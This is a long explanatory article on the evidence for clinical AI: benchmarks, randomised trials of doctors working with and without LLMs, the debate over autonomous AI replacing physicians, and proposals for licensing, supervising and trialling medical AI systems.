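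In the 2025 results, models generally did best at writing notes and communicating with patients, and worse at decision support and administration. The ranking is approximate because Bedi's team used different tests and scoring methods in each area, but it is still a reason not to assume that a model that is good at diagnosis will be good at the rest of the job.

MedHELM has broader coverage, but it is also a benchmark, so it does not show whether patients do better. *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a 2026 position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, notes that many health AI systems that were accurate on old records have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have brought benefits. It recommends using benchmarks to choose which systems to study further, and prospective studies to decide which to deploy.

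### The cost of waiting

That advice has a drawback, because patients are also harmed while researchers gather evidence. David Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated in 2023 that misdiagnosis of dangerous diseases kills or permanently disables about 795,000 people a year in the United States. That estimate may leave out people who get no diagnosis because they cannot see a doctor. OpenAI makes this argument about harm to defend its health products. Its representatives told reporters that many people lack timely care and that the average American appointment lasts less than 15 minutes.

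OpenAI also has some evidence that its models compare well with doctors. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a study in which physicians answered health questions in writing, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then compared these answers with those of several models. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the doctors' and found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to refer people for care. OpenAI ran the study itself, and the study assessed only written answers, but it included a comparison with doctors, which the Mount Sinai study lacked.

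The argument from delay is strongest where a person has no better source of advice, and where someone can correct a mistake before it does harm. It is weaker for a chatbot that people use alone to decide whether to go to hospital. The chatbot's benefit depends on what they would have done otherwise and whether they follow its advice, which diagnostic accuracy does not measure.

Suppose 1,000 people have an emergency and, without advice, 300 of them would wrongly stay at home. They all consult a chatbot that gives the right answer 92 percent of the time. If everyone follows its advice, 276 of the 300 go to hospital, while 56 of the other 700 are wrongly told to stay at home and do so, which means 220 more people get to hospital overall. But people inclined to stay at home may be hard to persuade. If only a quarter of the 276 act on the warning, while all 56 accept the false reassurance, the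 gain falls to 13 people. If slightly fewer people acted on the warning, the chatbot would be harmful overall, even though it was just as accurate.

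## Should AI assist doctors or work alone?

The Perspective favours AI used under accountable clinicians over patients using chatbots alone, but accepts that AI might do some well-defined tasks better on its own. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist at Edinburgh, similarly told the Science Media Centre that hospitals should test these systems as second-opinion tools, not as replacements.

Testing this collaboration requires the three-way comparison that Cornelisse described to The Medical Republic: AI alone, clinicians alone, and the two together. Suppose doctors score 70 percent on a set of cases by themselves and 80 percent with AI. The doctors have added something if the AI alone scores 75 percent, but if it scores 90, they have gained only 10 of the 20 points it could have added to their score, and the hospital needs to find out why.

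*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues instead that the relevant comparison is between doctors with AI and doctors without it, because regulators require human oversight anyway. That comparison is enough for a hospital that is only allowed to buy an assistant, but it cannot show whether the oversight helps, which is the question the Perspective raises.

### Two sets of borrowed cases

Two experiments in the Harvard–Beth Israel study resemble a three-way trial. Brodeur's team took the cases, marking schemes and doctors' scores from two randomised trials of GPT-4, and added answers from o1-preview. In both trials, the original researchers randomly assigned doctors to use their usual references with or without GPT-4, and also had GPT-4 answer the cases by itself.

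In the diagnosis trial, described in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases. The o1-preview model scored 97 percent on the same six unreleased cases. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps.

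In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 92 doctors five cases that asked how to manage a patient's care, which often has no single right answer. If a scan happens to reveal a lump in the lung, for example, an immediate biopsy may suit a patient who is unlikely to return for follow-up, while repeat scans may suit one who has little time to live. Panels of generalists and specialists wrote the marking schemes.

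| Median score | Management | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview alone | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-4 alone | 42% | 92% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 41% | 76% |
| Doctors without an LLM | 34% | 74% |

The management score for o1-preview is from the *Science* version; the early version by Brodeur and colleagues gives 86 percent. The doctors' low scores do not mean that they managed patients badly, because the schemes gave points for every answer the panel thought reasonable. A doctor could make a sound decision and still collect less than half the points.

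The schemes also deducted no points for wrong answers. Goh and colleagues warn that longer answers may have scored better because of their length, and this applies to o1-preview too. Its lead over the doctors with GPT-4 was 42.5 percentage points in the early version (95 percent confidence interval 25 to 60), so chance does not explain it. But some of the lead may come from listing more options, and different physicians marked o1-preview's answers and the doctors' answers.

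On the diagnosis cases, o1-preview scored an estimated 4 points higher than GPT-4 and 19 points higher than doctors using GPT-4, but none of its leads was statistically significant. GPT-4's smaller lead of 16 points over unassisted doctors in the original trial was significant, probably because GPT-4 had answered each case three times, while o1-preview's estimate is based on fewer answers and is less precise. The lack of significance does not show that the doctors did as well as o1-preview.

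No doctor used o1-preview in either experiment. The table compares o1-preview, a 2024 model, with doctors who had help from a 2023 model, so it cannot show how well those doctors would have done with o1-preview.

### Did the doctors defer to GPT-4?

In comments to the Science Media Centre, Wei Xing pointed to the management scores. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 41 percent, almost the same as GPT-4 alone and well above doctors without it. Xing suggested that the doctors may have unconsciously deferred to the AI instead of thinking independently.

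The diagnosis trial does not fit this explanation. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent, only two points more than doctors without it, but they would have scored about 92 percent if they had adopted its answers. All 22 of the doctors whose transcripts survived had used GPT-4, so they had not ignored it.

The timings also give some reason to doubt Xing's account. Doctors with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each management case. Someone who simply accepts an answer would usually finish sooner, although reading and rewording a long reply takes time. Goh's team suggest that the chatbot may have served as a "time out" that led doctors to think more about the patient's circumstances.

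Equal averages do not mean identical answers, since a doctor and GPT-4 could each score 42 percent by naming different reasonable steps. The true averages may also differ, because the confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 points in the doctors' favour to 9 in GPT-4's. A simpler explanation for the doctors' gain is that they added some of GPT-4's suggestions to their own, and the marking scheme rewarded additions.

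At least two things could explain why the doctors gained so little in the diagnosis trial. The researchers had refined their prompt for GPT-4, while the doctors wrote their own, so the doctors may have received worse answers than the researchers did. Or they may have received good answers and given them too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School found the second problem in a study of 227 radiologists, described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI read chest X-rays better than most of the radiologists, but giving them its results did not improve their accuracy on average, because they discounted those results.

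Clinicians do sometimes defer to wrong AI advice. The biased X-ray models in Jabbour's study made clinicians less accurate, and Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained to use AI. These studies are better evidence for Xing's concern than the management scores are, because the researchers supplied bad advice and measured how often people took it. Goh's team could look for deference in their own data by checking whether doctors with GPT-4 made the same mistakes as the model more often than doctors without it.

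### Changing who goes first

If the doctors in the diagnosis trial were using GPT-4 badly, a better way of working with it might help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), with 70 clinicians and the same six cases. They used written instructions, not retraining, to make GPT-4 analyse the case itself, compare its analysis with the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticise each proposed diagnosis.

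One group of doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. Average scores were 85 percent for the AI-first group and 82 percent for the AI-second group, compared with 75 percent for doctors using conventional resources. The three-point difference between the AI groups was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored about nine points higher, a significant difference.

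The second group scored 75 percent before seeing the AI's opinion. Part of that group's improvement could therefore come from looking at the case a second time, which can help even without new advice. The AI-first group's ten-point lead is more convincing, because those doctors were randomly assigned to a separate group and answered only once.

Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the second group's cases and fell in 12. Everett's team stress the 12, about 8 percent, because the tool would be hard to call safe if those changes harmed patients. The AI was also influenced by the doctors' answers, which the researchers had instructed it to disregard. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. A second opinion that repeats the first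 gives false reassurance, so a hospital using such a tool should withhold the doctor's view from the AI until it has finished.

Maw, Pandita and Burden (2026), in *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI*, cite the trial as evidence that targeted training and careful workflow design make AI more useful. The trial is fairly good evidence for workflow design, but it provides little evidence about training because both groups got the same short demonstration. The participants also had more experience with chatbots than those in the 2024 trial. The researchers would have needed a third group using ordinary GPT-4 to separate these influences.

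The evidence is also narrower than the number of papers suggests. Brodeur's diagnosis experiment, the Goh trial and the Everett trial all used the same six cases, and Rodman and Horvitz co-authored all three papers.

### How large is the average benefit?

Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) describes a meta-analysis by Tretow, Ergon and colleagues. The analysis pooled 42 studies of physicians working with and without LLMs, published between January 2020 and June 2026. LLM assistance improved diagnostic accuracy, with a Hedges' *g* of 0.22 (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27).

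Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, with a small correction for sample size. It allows researchers to combine studies that used different marking schemes. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the share of unassisted doctors whom the average assisted doctor would outscore is

Φ(0.22) ≈ 0.59, or about 59 percent,

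where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With no benefit the figure would be 50 percent, and the confidence interval corresponds to a range of 57 to 61. In Goh's management trial, where scores varied by about 16 points around the average, a *g* of 0.22 would be worth between three and four points.

This gain is small but probably not due to chance. The first version, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, covered 15 studies and reported a *g* of 0.20. Adding a year's research nearly tripled the number of studies but hardly changed the estimate. This might mean that better models have not helped doctors much more than earlier ones did, though many of the newer papers will have tested old models because publication is slow.

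The benefit also varied by specialty and model, and most of the studies were simulations or had not yet been peer-reviewed. The analysis compares doctors with and without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors using AI did better or worse than the AI alone.

The benefit of AI is clearer in narrower tasks. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported reading of mammograms raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Finding a suspicious area on an image is a much more limited task than working out why someone is ill, and the AI used for it is not an LLM.

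### Faster, but no more accurate

Prof. Valmed is an LLM system built for medicine. Since March 2025 it has carried the CE mark that allows its sale for medical use in the European Union. In the ALLIANCE trial, Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg and colleagues tested it with 82 physicians in Germany and Norway. Each physician diagnosed three patients from published case reports of uncommon rheumatic diseases. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists.

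MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 33.3 percent of cases with Prof. Valmed and 35.0 percent without it. The system alone was also correct in 33.3 percent. Physicians using it took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for physicians without it, who could use any resource except an LLM.

Physicians in both groups had also given a diagnosis before looking anything up. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that 22.2 percent of these initial diagnoses were correct in the AI group and 23.3 percent in the control group. The percentages imply that the groups had 42 and 40 physicians, and that each group improved from 28 correct answers to 42. Prof. Valmed helped, but no more than searching ordinary references did.

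Halving the time is still useful in a busy clinic if the answers are no worse. The trial was too small to establish this, and with only three cases, chance could strongly affect the results. A system could score 33.3 percent by solving the same case every time and missing the other two. When a correct diagnosis anywhere in a physician's three suggestions counted, physicians with Prof. Valmed scored 49.2 percent and those without it scored 39.2 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a real one.

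Knitza's team were more worried about confidence. In the AI group, average confidence rose from 39 to 57 percent, while accuracy rose from 22 to 33 percent. The control group was also overconfident, so AI was not the only cause. But further analysis suggested that physicians often relied on Prof. Valmed when they should not have, and seldom failed to rely on it when they should have. ALLIANCE therefore fits Xing's explanation better than the management trial does.

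### The case for leaving the doctor out

In August 2026, JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, which challenges the idea of supervised AI. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla. They argue that autonomous AI will probably outperform AI-aided physicians on "cognitive" tasks, by which they mean gathering information from patients, making diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatments that follow guidelines and managing chronic diseases.

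They claim that AI already matches or beats physicians at all five. They expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving while physicians who depend on it may lose their skills. They then argue that once AI is consistently better than people at a task, it is also better than people and AI together, so a doctor who checks its work would make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" real workflows by 2030, as quoted by Owens (2026) in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*.

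Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) relies largely on simulations to compare AI with physicians. In one, doctors judged Google's AMIE system to be better than physicians at questioning actors who played patients. The article also uses Microsoft's 2025 comparison, in which the doctors had no reference materials. On teams, it cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results where people were better than AI, but produced worse results than AI alone where AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that physician-AI teams did not outperform AI alone.

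The article attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, a tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that the program is more accurate. This is the reverse of Xing's explanation, but the two can apply to different doctors, or to the same doctor at different times. Either would stop a doctor working with AI from doing better than the AI alone.

A doctor who checks an AI's diagnoses could improve a weak system's results but worsen a strong one's. A hypothetical doctor might correct 40 percent of an AI's errors but also overrule 10 percent of its correct answers. If the AI is right about 60 patients in 100, the doctor fixes 16 errors and introduces 6, which raises the number of correct diagnoses to 70. If the AI is right about 90, the same doctor fixes 4 errors and introduces 9, which lowers the number to 85. The doctor is equally competent in both cases, but the stronger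 AI leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to overrule.

Two of the authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI healthcare company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

### The doctors' reply

The American Medical Association (AMA), which has a stake in the question because it represents US physicians, prefers the term "augmented intelligence". In the same week as the JAMA article, it released a framework in which physicians remain central to care and responsible for human connection, clinical judgement and the proper use of technology. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens that AI tools add to the practice of medicine, which he called an art, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them.

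This does not answer Emanuel, who confines his claim to cognitive tasks and accepts that surgery and other physical procedures still need people. Whyte's objections to the evidence are stronger. According to 凤凰网, he pointed out that some of the cited studies were simulations rather than blinded trials, and that others contradict the conclusion. He also cited research from February 2026 in which most people had trouble getting the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. Emanuel replied that the article is a forecast for four years from now.

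The physician Robert Wachter raised a similar problem. He accepts that AI often beats doctors when someone has already selected the relevant facts, but doubts that patients know which facts matter. In an Oxford study, chatbots did much worse when members of the public described a case to them than when given the written vignette. In a response published in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were describing somebody else's illness. One participant turned "the worst headache" of a patient's life into a bad headache, which a real sufferer would be less likely to do. The objection is fair, but it does not show that real patients would mention everything important.

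Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 visits. An AI questioned each patient online and recommended treatment. A physician then saw the patient, with access to the AI's recommendation, and made the final decision. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations higher than the physicians' final decisions. This is the best evidence for Emanuel and Baker-Butler's position because the patients were real and the AI had collected the information itself.

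The evidence also comes from easy cases. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the visits were to a virtual urgent care service, mostly for breathing and urinary complaints, and that the reviewers were not blinded. The AI made no recommendation in 21 percent of cases because its confidence was too low. The physicians also had access to the AI's advice, though they may not all have read it.

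Wachter still disagrees about what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. He compares them to a hotel doorman, whose other services become obvious only after an automatic door has replaced him. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a less accurate doctor in charge might kill someone, unlike keeping a doorman. This reply would settle the disagreement if the doctor did make care less accurate.

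The argument has since become political. In late September, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) reports that physicians objected strongly. Kennedy's claim was much less careful than Emanuel's but also less radical, because a second opinion keeps AI in the supporting role that the AMA recommends.

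### Which premises do the trials support?

Four of the trials above measured all three arrangements. The first row gives medians and the other rows give averages or overall accuracy, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Trial | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Doctors without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, diagnosis | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| Goh, management | 43.7% | 43.0% | 35.7% |
| Everett, diagnosis | 87% | 82–85% | 75% |
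| ALLIANCE, diagnosis | 33.3% | 33.3% | 35.0% |

There is good evidence that AI can beat doctors working alone on written cases in general medicine. ALLIANCE is a useful exception because Prof. Valmed is a certified medical product, not a laboratory prototype. The evidence is weaker for the other cognitive tasks. GPT-4's lead over unassisted doctors on management was not quite statistically significant, although o1-preview's much higher score on the same cases suggests that newer models have moved well ahead.

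That improvement supports half of the claim that the gap will widen, but the evidence for the other half, that doctors will lose their skills, is weaker. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of unassisted colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

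Only the first trial clearly supports the premise that AI does worse when a doctor is involved, and its doctors used an ordinary chatbot with little guidance. In the other three, doctors with AI did about as well as the AI alone. Everett's result suggests that much of the loss in the first trial came from how the doctors and GPT-4 worked together, and that better design can recover it. Emanuel's article treats the loss as almost inevitable, which these trials do not support.

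These results don't support the AMA either, because none of them shows doctors clearly improving on the AI's own score. If a doctor's involvement makes AI safer, these measures did not detect it. They may be the wrong measures, since a doctor who worsened several minor answers but stopped one lethal prescription would appear to have made things worse. Researchers would need to count serious errors separately, which takes far more than six cases.

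There are also options between having a doctor check every answer and having no doctor at all. For some narrow tasks, AI already does well without one. Sánchez describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease with no specialist reviewing the images. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87 percent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of those without it. Emanuel's article cites a randomised trial in which a voice-based AI adjusted patients' insulin. Patients using the AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The Perspective leaves room for well-defined tasks like these.

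Rajpurkar proposes dividing the work by case. The AI would handle the X-rays it was confident about, and radiologists would read the rest, seeing its opinion only when they were unsure. This would avoid most of the pointless overruling in the example above, because doctors would spend their time on the cases where the AI was most likely to be wrong. The plan depends on the AI being less confident in those cases. The urgent care system could at least decline to give advice, and did so in a fifth of cases, but the chatbots in the psychiatric triage test were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

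## How could a clinical AI be tested, certified and supervised?

The Perspective discusses certifying clinical AI in stages, much as hospitals and licensing boards certify new doctors. A system would start by answering clinicians' questions, then practise under supervision, and might later gain more autonomy. US regulators do not yet certify AI this way, and few studies have produced the evidence required for the later stages. One of the few is a randomised trial of more than 9,000 patients in Kenya, where AI advice improved clinicians' notes but did not significantly reduce treatment failures.

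### What a licence would involve

The staged scheme probably comes from a 2025 *Lancet* article by Rajpurkar and Topol, *A clinical certification pathway for generalist medical AI systems*. A generalist system is hard to regulate because it has no single task that a regulator could test.

Several American groups have worked out what a licence might require. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published one of the most specific proposals in JAMA on 29 April 2026, the day before the Perspective. Wachter and Emanuel later disagreed in public about whether doctors should check an AI's work, but here they agreed that an autonomous system needs a licence. Bergman described the process to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of an AI that provides primary care in a rural clinic short of doctors:

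1. **Examination.** The AI has to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialty exams.
2. **Supervised practice.** It then sees a set number of patients in the clinic, and human clinicians review the cases.
3. **Limited licence.** If it does well enough, it may perform defined tasks there. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician.
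4. **Renewal.** The licence lasts one or two years, and monitoring continues throughout.

The other proposals have similar stages and differ mainly in who would be in charge. Bergman's team wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the federal health department. Developers' fees would fund the office, and its certification would bind the states. Eric Bressman and colleagues would give more of the work to existing bodies. According to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, selected health systems would run the supervised pilots, state medical boards would handle discipline, and a federal body would keep standards consistent.

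Bakul Patel, who works on regulation at Google, and David Blumenthal of Harvard suggest that clinical AI should be overseen by either the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or a new public-private board with the power to withdraw certification. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, reports that they consider existing medical device rules "ill equipped" for generative AI. The FDA has considered a similar approach. Digital Health Insights describes an FDA paper that outlines a "board exam" covering knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and the ability to generalise, along with supervised piloting and periodic re-evaluation.

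Most leading models would probably pass the examination. Brodeur said in a statement quoted by Angelo that models now score close to 100 percent on multiple-choice tests. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) summarises a benchmark called NOHARM, which found that a model's safety was only moderately correlated with its scores on existing benchmarks. Specialists rated 4,249 possible decisions in 100 real consultations for NOHARM. The 31 LLMs tested made recommendations that could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2 percent of cases.

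Most of the testing would therefore have to happen during the supervised stage, which has to be long to detect rare errors. If reviewers find no serious errors in *n* cases, they can be 95 percent confidently sure only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. A clinic that reviewed 300 cases without finding a serious error could rule out a rate above 1 percent, but it would need 3,000 cases to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000.

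### How far does a model resemble a trainee?

Residency also teaches trainee doctors, who see what happens to the people they treat and adjust. The position paper *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* argues that this experience is almost entirely missing from medical AI, which mostly learns from publications, guidelines, exam questions, notes and images. The only major exception it identifies is a class of models that are trained solely on sequences of events in health records and do not work with language. A supervised period would test an LLM, but the LLM would learn nothing lasting from it unless the developer retrained it on the results.

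In some ways a model is easier to certify than a person. Before the model is used with any patient, a developer can test it on 10,000 cases, including emergencies that a trainee might see once a year. The developer can also correct a fault in every copy at once.

Copies of a model also repeat its errors. If two doctors each miss a dangerous disease in 10 percent of the patients who have it, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it in only 1 percent. Two copies of a model with the same miss rate will tend to miss the same patients, so together they might still miss close to 10 percent. The real contrast is smaller, because doctors study the same textbooks and find the same cases hard, which makes their mistakes partly correlated too. But a popular model could be used on millions of patients, far more than any doctor sees, and a flaw in it could affect everyone with a particular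 unusual symptom before anyone noticed.

Licensing a doctor also works only if the person who passed the exam is the one who treats patients. Developers can replace an AI model overnight, sometimes for reasons unrelated to medicine, so a licence for an AI model would have to name a version and specify which changes require a new test.

Supervision is harder to scale than the model. A senior doctor can watch a resident closely at first and less closely later, but the usual plan for AI agents is "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which the system acts by itself while people monitor it and take over difficult cases. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) compares the human in this arrangement to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student appears at the office. Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's digital health advisory committee, told Craven that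 clinicians are already too stretched to audit every output.

Nica, Istrate and Povoa (2026) argue in *Passing is not entrusting* that accountability also differs between doctors and AI models. A doctor who makes a serious mistake may lose the right to practise. Withdrawing a model's licence would penalise its developer, so a certificate would also have to establish which people and companies are accountable for the model's work.

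### AMIE at Beth Israel

A Beth Israel clinic has tried something close to the supervised stage with AMIE, Google's experimental chatbot for questioning patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested it with 100 adults who had booked urgent primary care appointments. The team included Brodeur and Rodman from the *Science* study. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit. AMIE then suggested possible diagnoses, and the patient's doctor received the transcript.

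A supervising physician watched every chat on a shared screen, with instructions to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the conversation might cause harm, or if the patient asked. No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 chats, but by the rule above, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3 percent. Supervisors commented three times, once to correct AMIE's statement that a patient's past operation had not yet happened.

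Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's answers used patient records to establish a final diagnosis for each of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of them (90 percent) and had put it first for 55 (56 percent). For 52 of the 98, the diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement and no test had confirmed it. Many of those clinicians had read AMIE's suggestions beforehand, so AMIE may have influenced some of the diagnoses that the researchers used to score it.

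Reviewers who did not know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's own clinicians in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists an earlier simulation, with actors as patients, in which AMIE was more accurate than the doctors. Its first three diagnoses included the right one in 90 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent for the doctors. Those doctors had to communicate by text chat, while the clinicians in the clinic could examine people, read their records and consult AMIE's transcript.

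In 57 percent of the 44 surveys from clinicians who had read the transcript or summary, the clinician thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The study had no control group, so nobody can tell whether the changes helped. The researchers excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, as well as people whose records did not list English as their main language or who had no computer. Halfway through, after 50 chats, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow, so this small study tested two versions.

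AMIE's confidence rose during the conversations but was unrelated to its accuracy, which is a problem for plans like Rajpurkar's that divide cases by the AI's confidence.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult, provide much of the care. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what the clinician enters and offer advice automatically. A red alert means the model has classified something in the record as wrong or harmful.

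In an early evaluation covering 39,849 visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) found that clinicians with an AI decision-support tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The results are encouraging, but this was a quality-improvement study, and fewer errors do not necessarily mean healthier patients.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI decision support tool, and followed their patients for 14 days. They randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who learns something from the AI with one patient will remember it with the next.

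| Result | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went into hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly lower in the group without AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment mattered because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the split was 90 and 585. In absolute terms, the estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

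Expert reviewers judged that clinicians with AI wrote better notes, with 74 percent higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71 percent higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) put this result in its headline. But the reviewers were reading notes, and a tool that comments on notes may improve what clinicians write down more than the care they give.

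The red alerts suggest one reason why outcomes changed so little. Experts considered 918 of 1,000 alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. Since most of the advice was sound, many of these clinicians probably gave good advice too little weight, like the radiologists in Rajpurkar's study.

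Agweyu's team attributed no serious harm to the tool, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with AI, more than the four cents the model cost to run, but this comparison leaves out the other costs of building and maintaining such a system. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, so the tool had less to correct there than it might elsewhere. Fourteen days is also too short to show the benefit of catching a problem like high blood pressure.

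### Designing a more decisive trial

A trial that met the requirements in the Perspective could start with a limited task, such as suggesting diagnoses and next tests for adults who visit a primary care clinic with a new symptom. The protocol would list uses the tool is not intended for, and the researchers would record how often people used it in those ways.

Before the trial, the tool would run on the clinic's own patients with no one acting on its output, to show whether it works on local records before it can affect anyone's care. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, includes this step in its deployment plan. Bergman considers local checks essential, and cites a widely used sepsis warning system as proof that a vendor's good results may not carry over to another hospital.

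The researchers would then randomise clinicians to work with or without the AI. A third group of patients would use the AI alone, which is the hardest part to justify ethically. This arm could begin with low-risk complaints and a physician watching each conversation, as at Beth Israel, provided that the researchers counted every intervention by the physician as a failure of the AI. Otherwise the physician's corrections would improve the results of the AI-only arm.

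The main outcome would be whether patients recovered, and this makes the trial large. Suppose that treatment normally fails for 2 percent of patients and the AI reduces this to 1.5 percent. An 80 percent chance of detecting the difference requires about 10,800 patients per group if the patients are independent. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the number must be multiplied by

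1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and *ρ* measures how alike their results are. With 90 patients each, as in Kenya, and a *ρ* of only 0.01, the multiplier is 1.89. Each group then needs about 20,000 patients, and three groups need about 61,000. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000.

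Researchers would need to count harms separately, especially the unnecessary tests that o1-preview and o3 tended to propose. AMIE's lower marks for cost-effectiveness suggest the same problem. The researchers would track tests, prescriptions and referrals, and what followed from them. Deciding which tests were unnecessary requires someone who knows the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a good method, used at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan and could revise it after seeing an LLM's feedback. Physicians at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, and judged the plans without knowing which version they were reading. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided another check that did not depend on anyone's notes.

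The protocol should also name the groups of patients to compare, such as older people or those who do not speak the main local language. Detecting a difference in benefit between two equal halves of the patients takes about four times as many people as detecting an average benefit of the same size. A single trial will often be too small for this, so monitoring has to continue afterwards.

The model should stay fixed during the trial. When the developer later updates it, the hospital could rerun test cases that the developer has never seen, put the new version through another silent period, and watch for changes in errors and test orders. The arthroplasty review recommends deciding in advance which results will lead a hospital to restrict or withdraw a tool. Researchers already have standards for much of the paperwork, and *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging* lists SPIRIT-AI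 for AI trial protocols and CONSORT-AI for reporting the results.

### What US law requires now

US law does not require such a trial for every clinical AI. Since 2016 it has exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for its recommendations and not rely primarily on them. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. According to a commentary republished by the speakers' agency WWSG, the FDA is more concerned with software meant to make a definitive decision than with software that informs a doctor's independent judgement.

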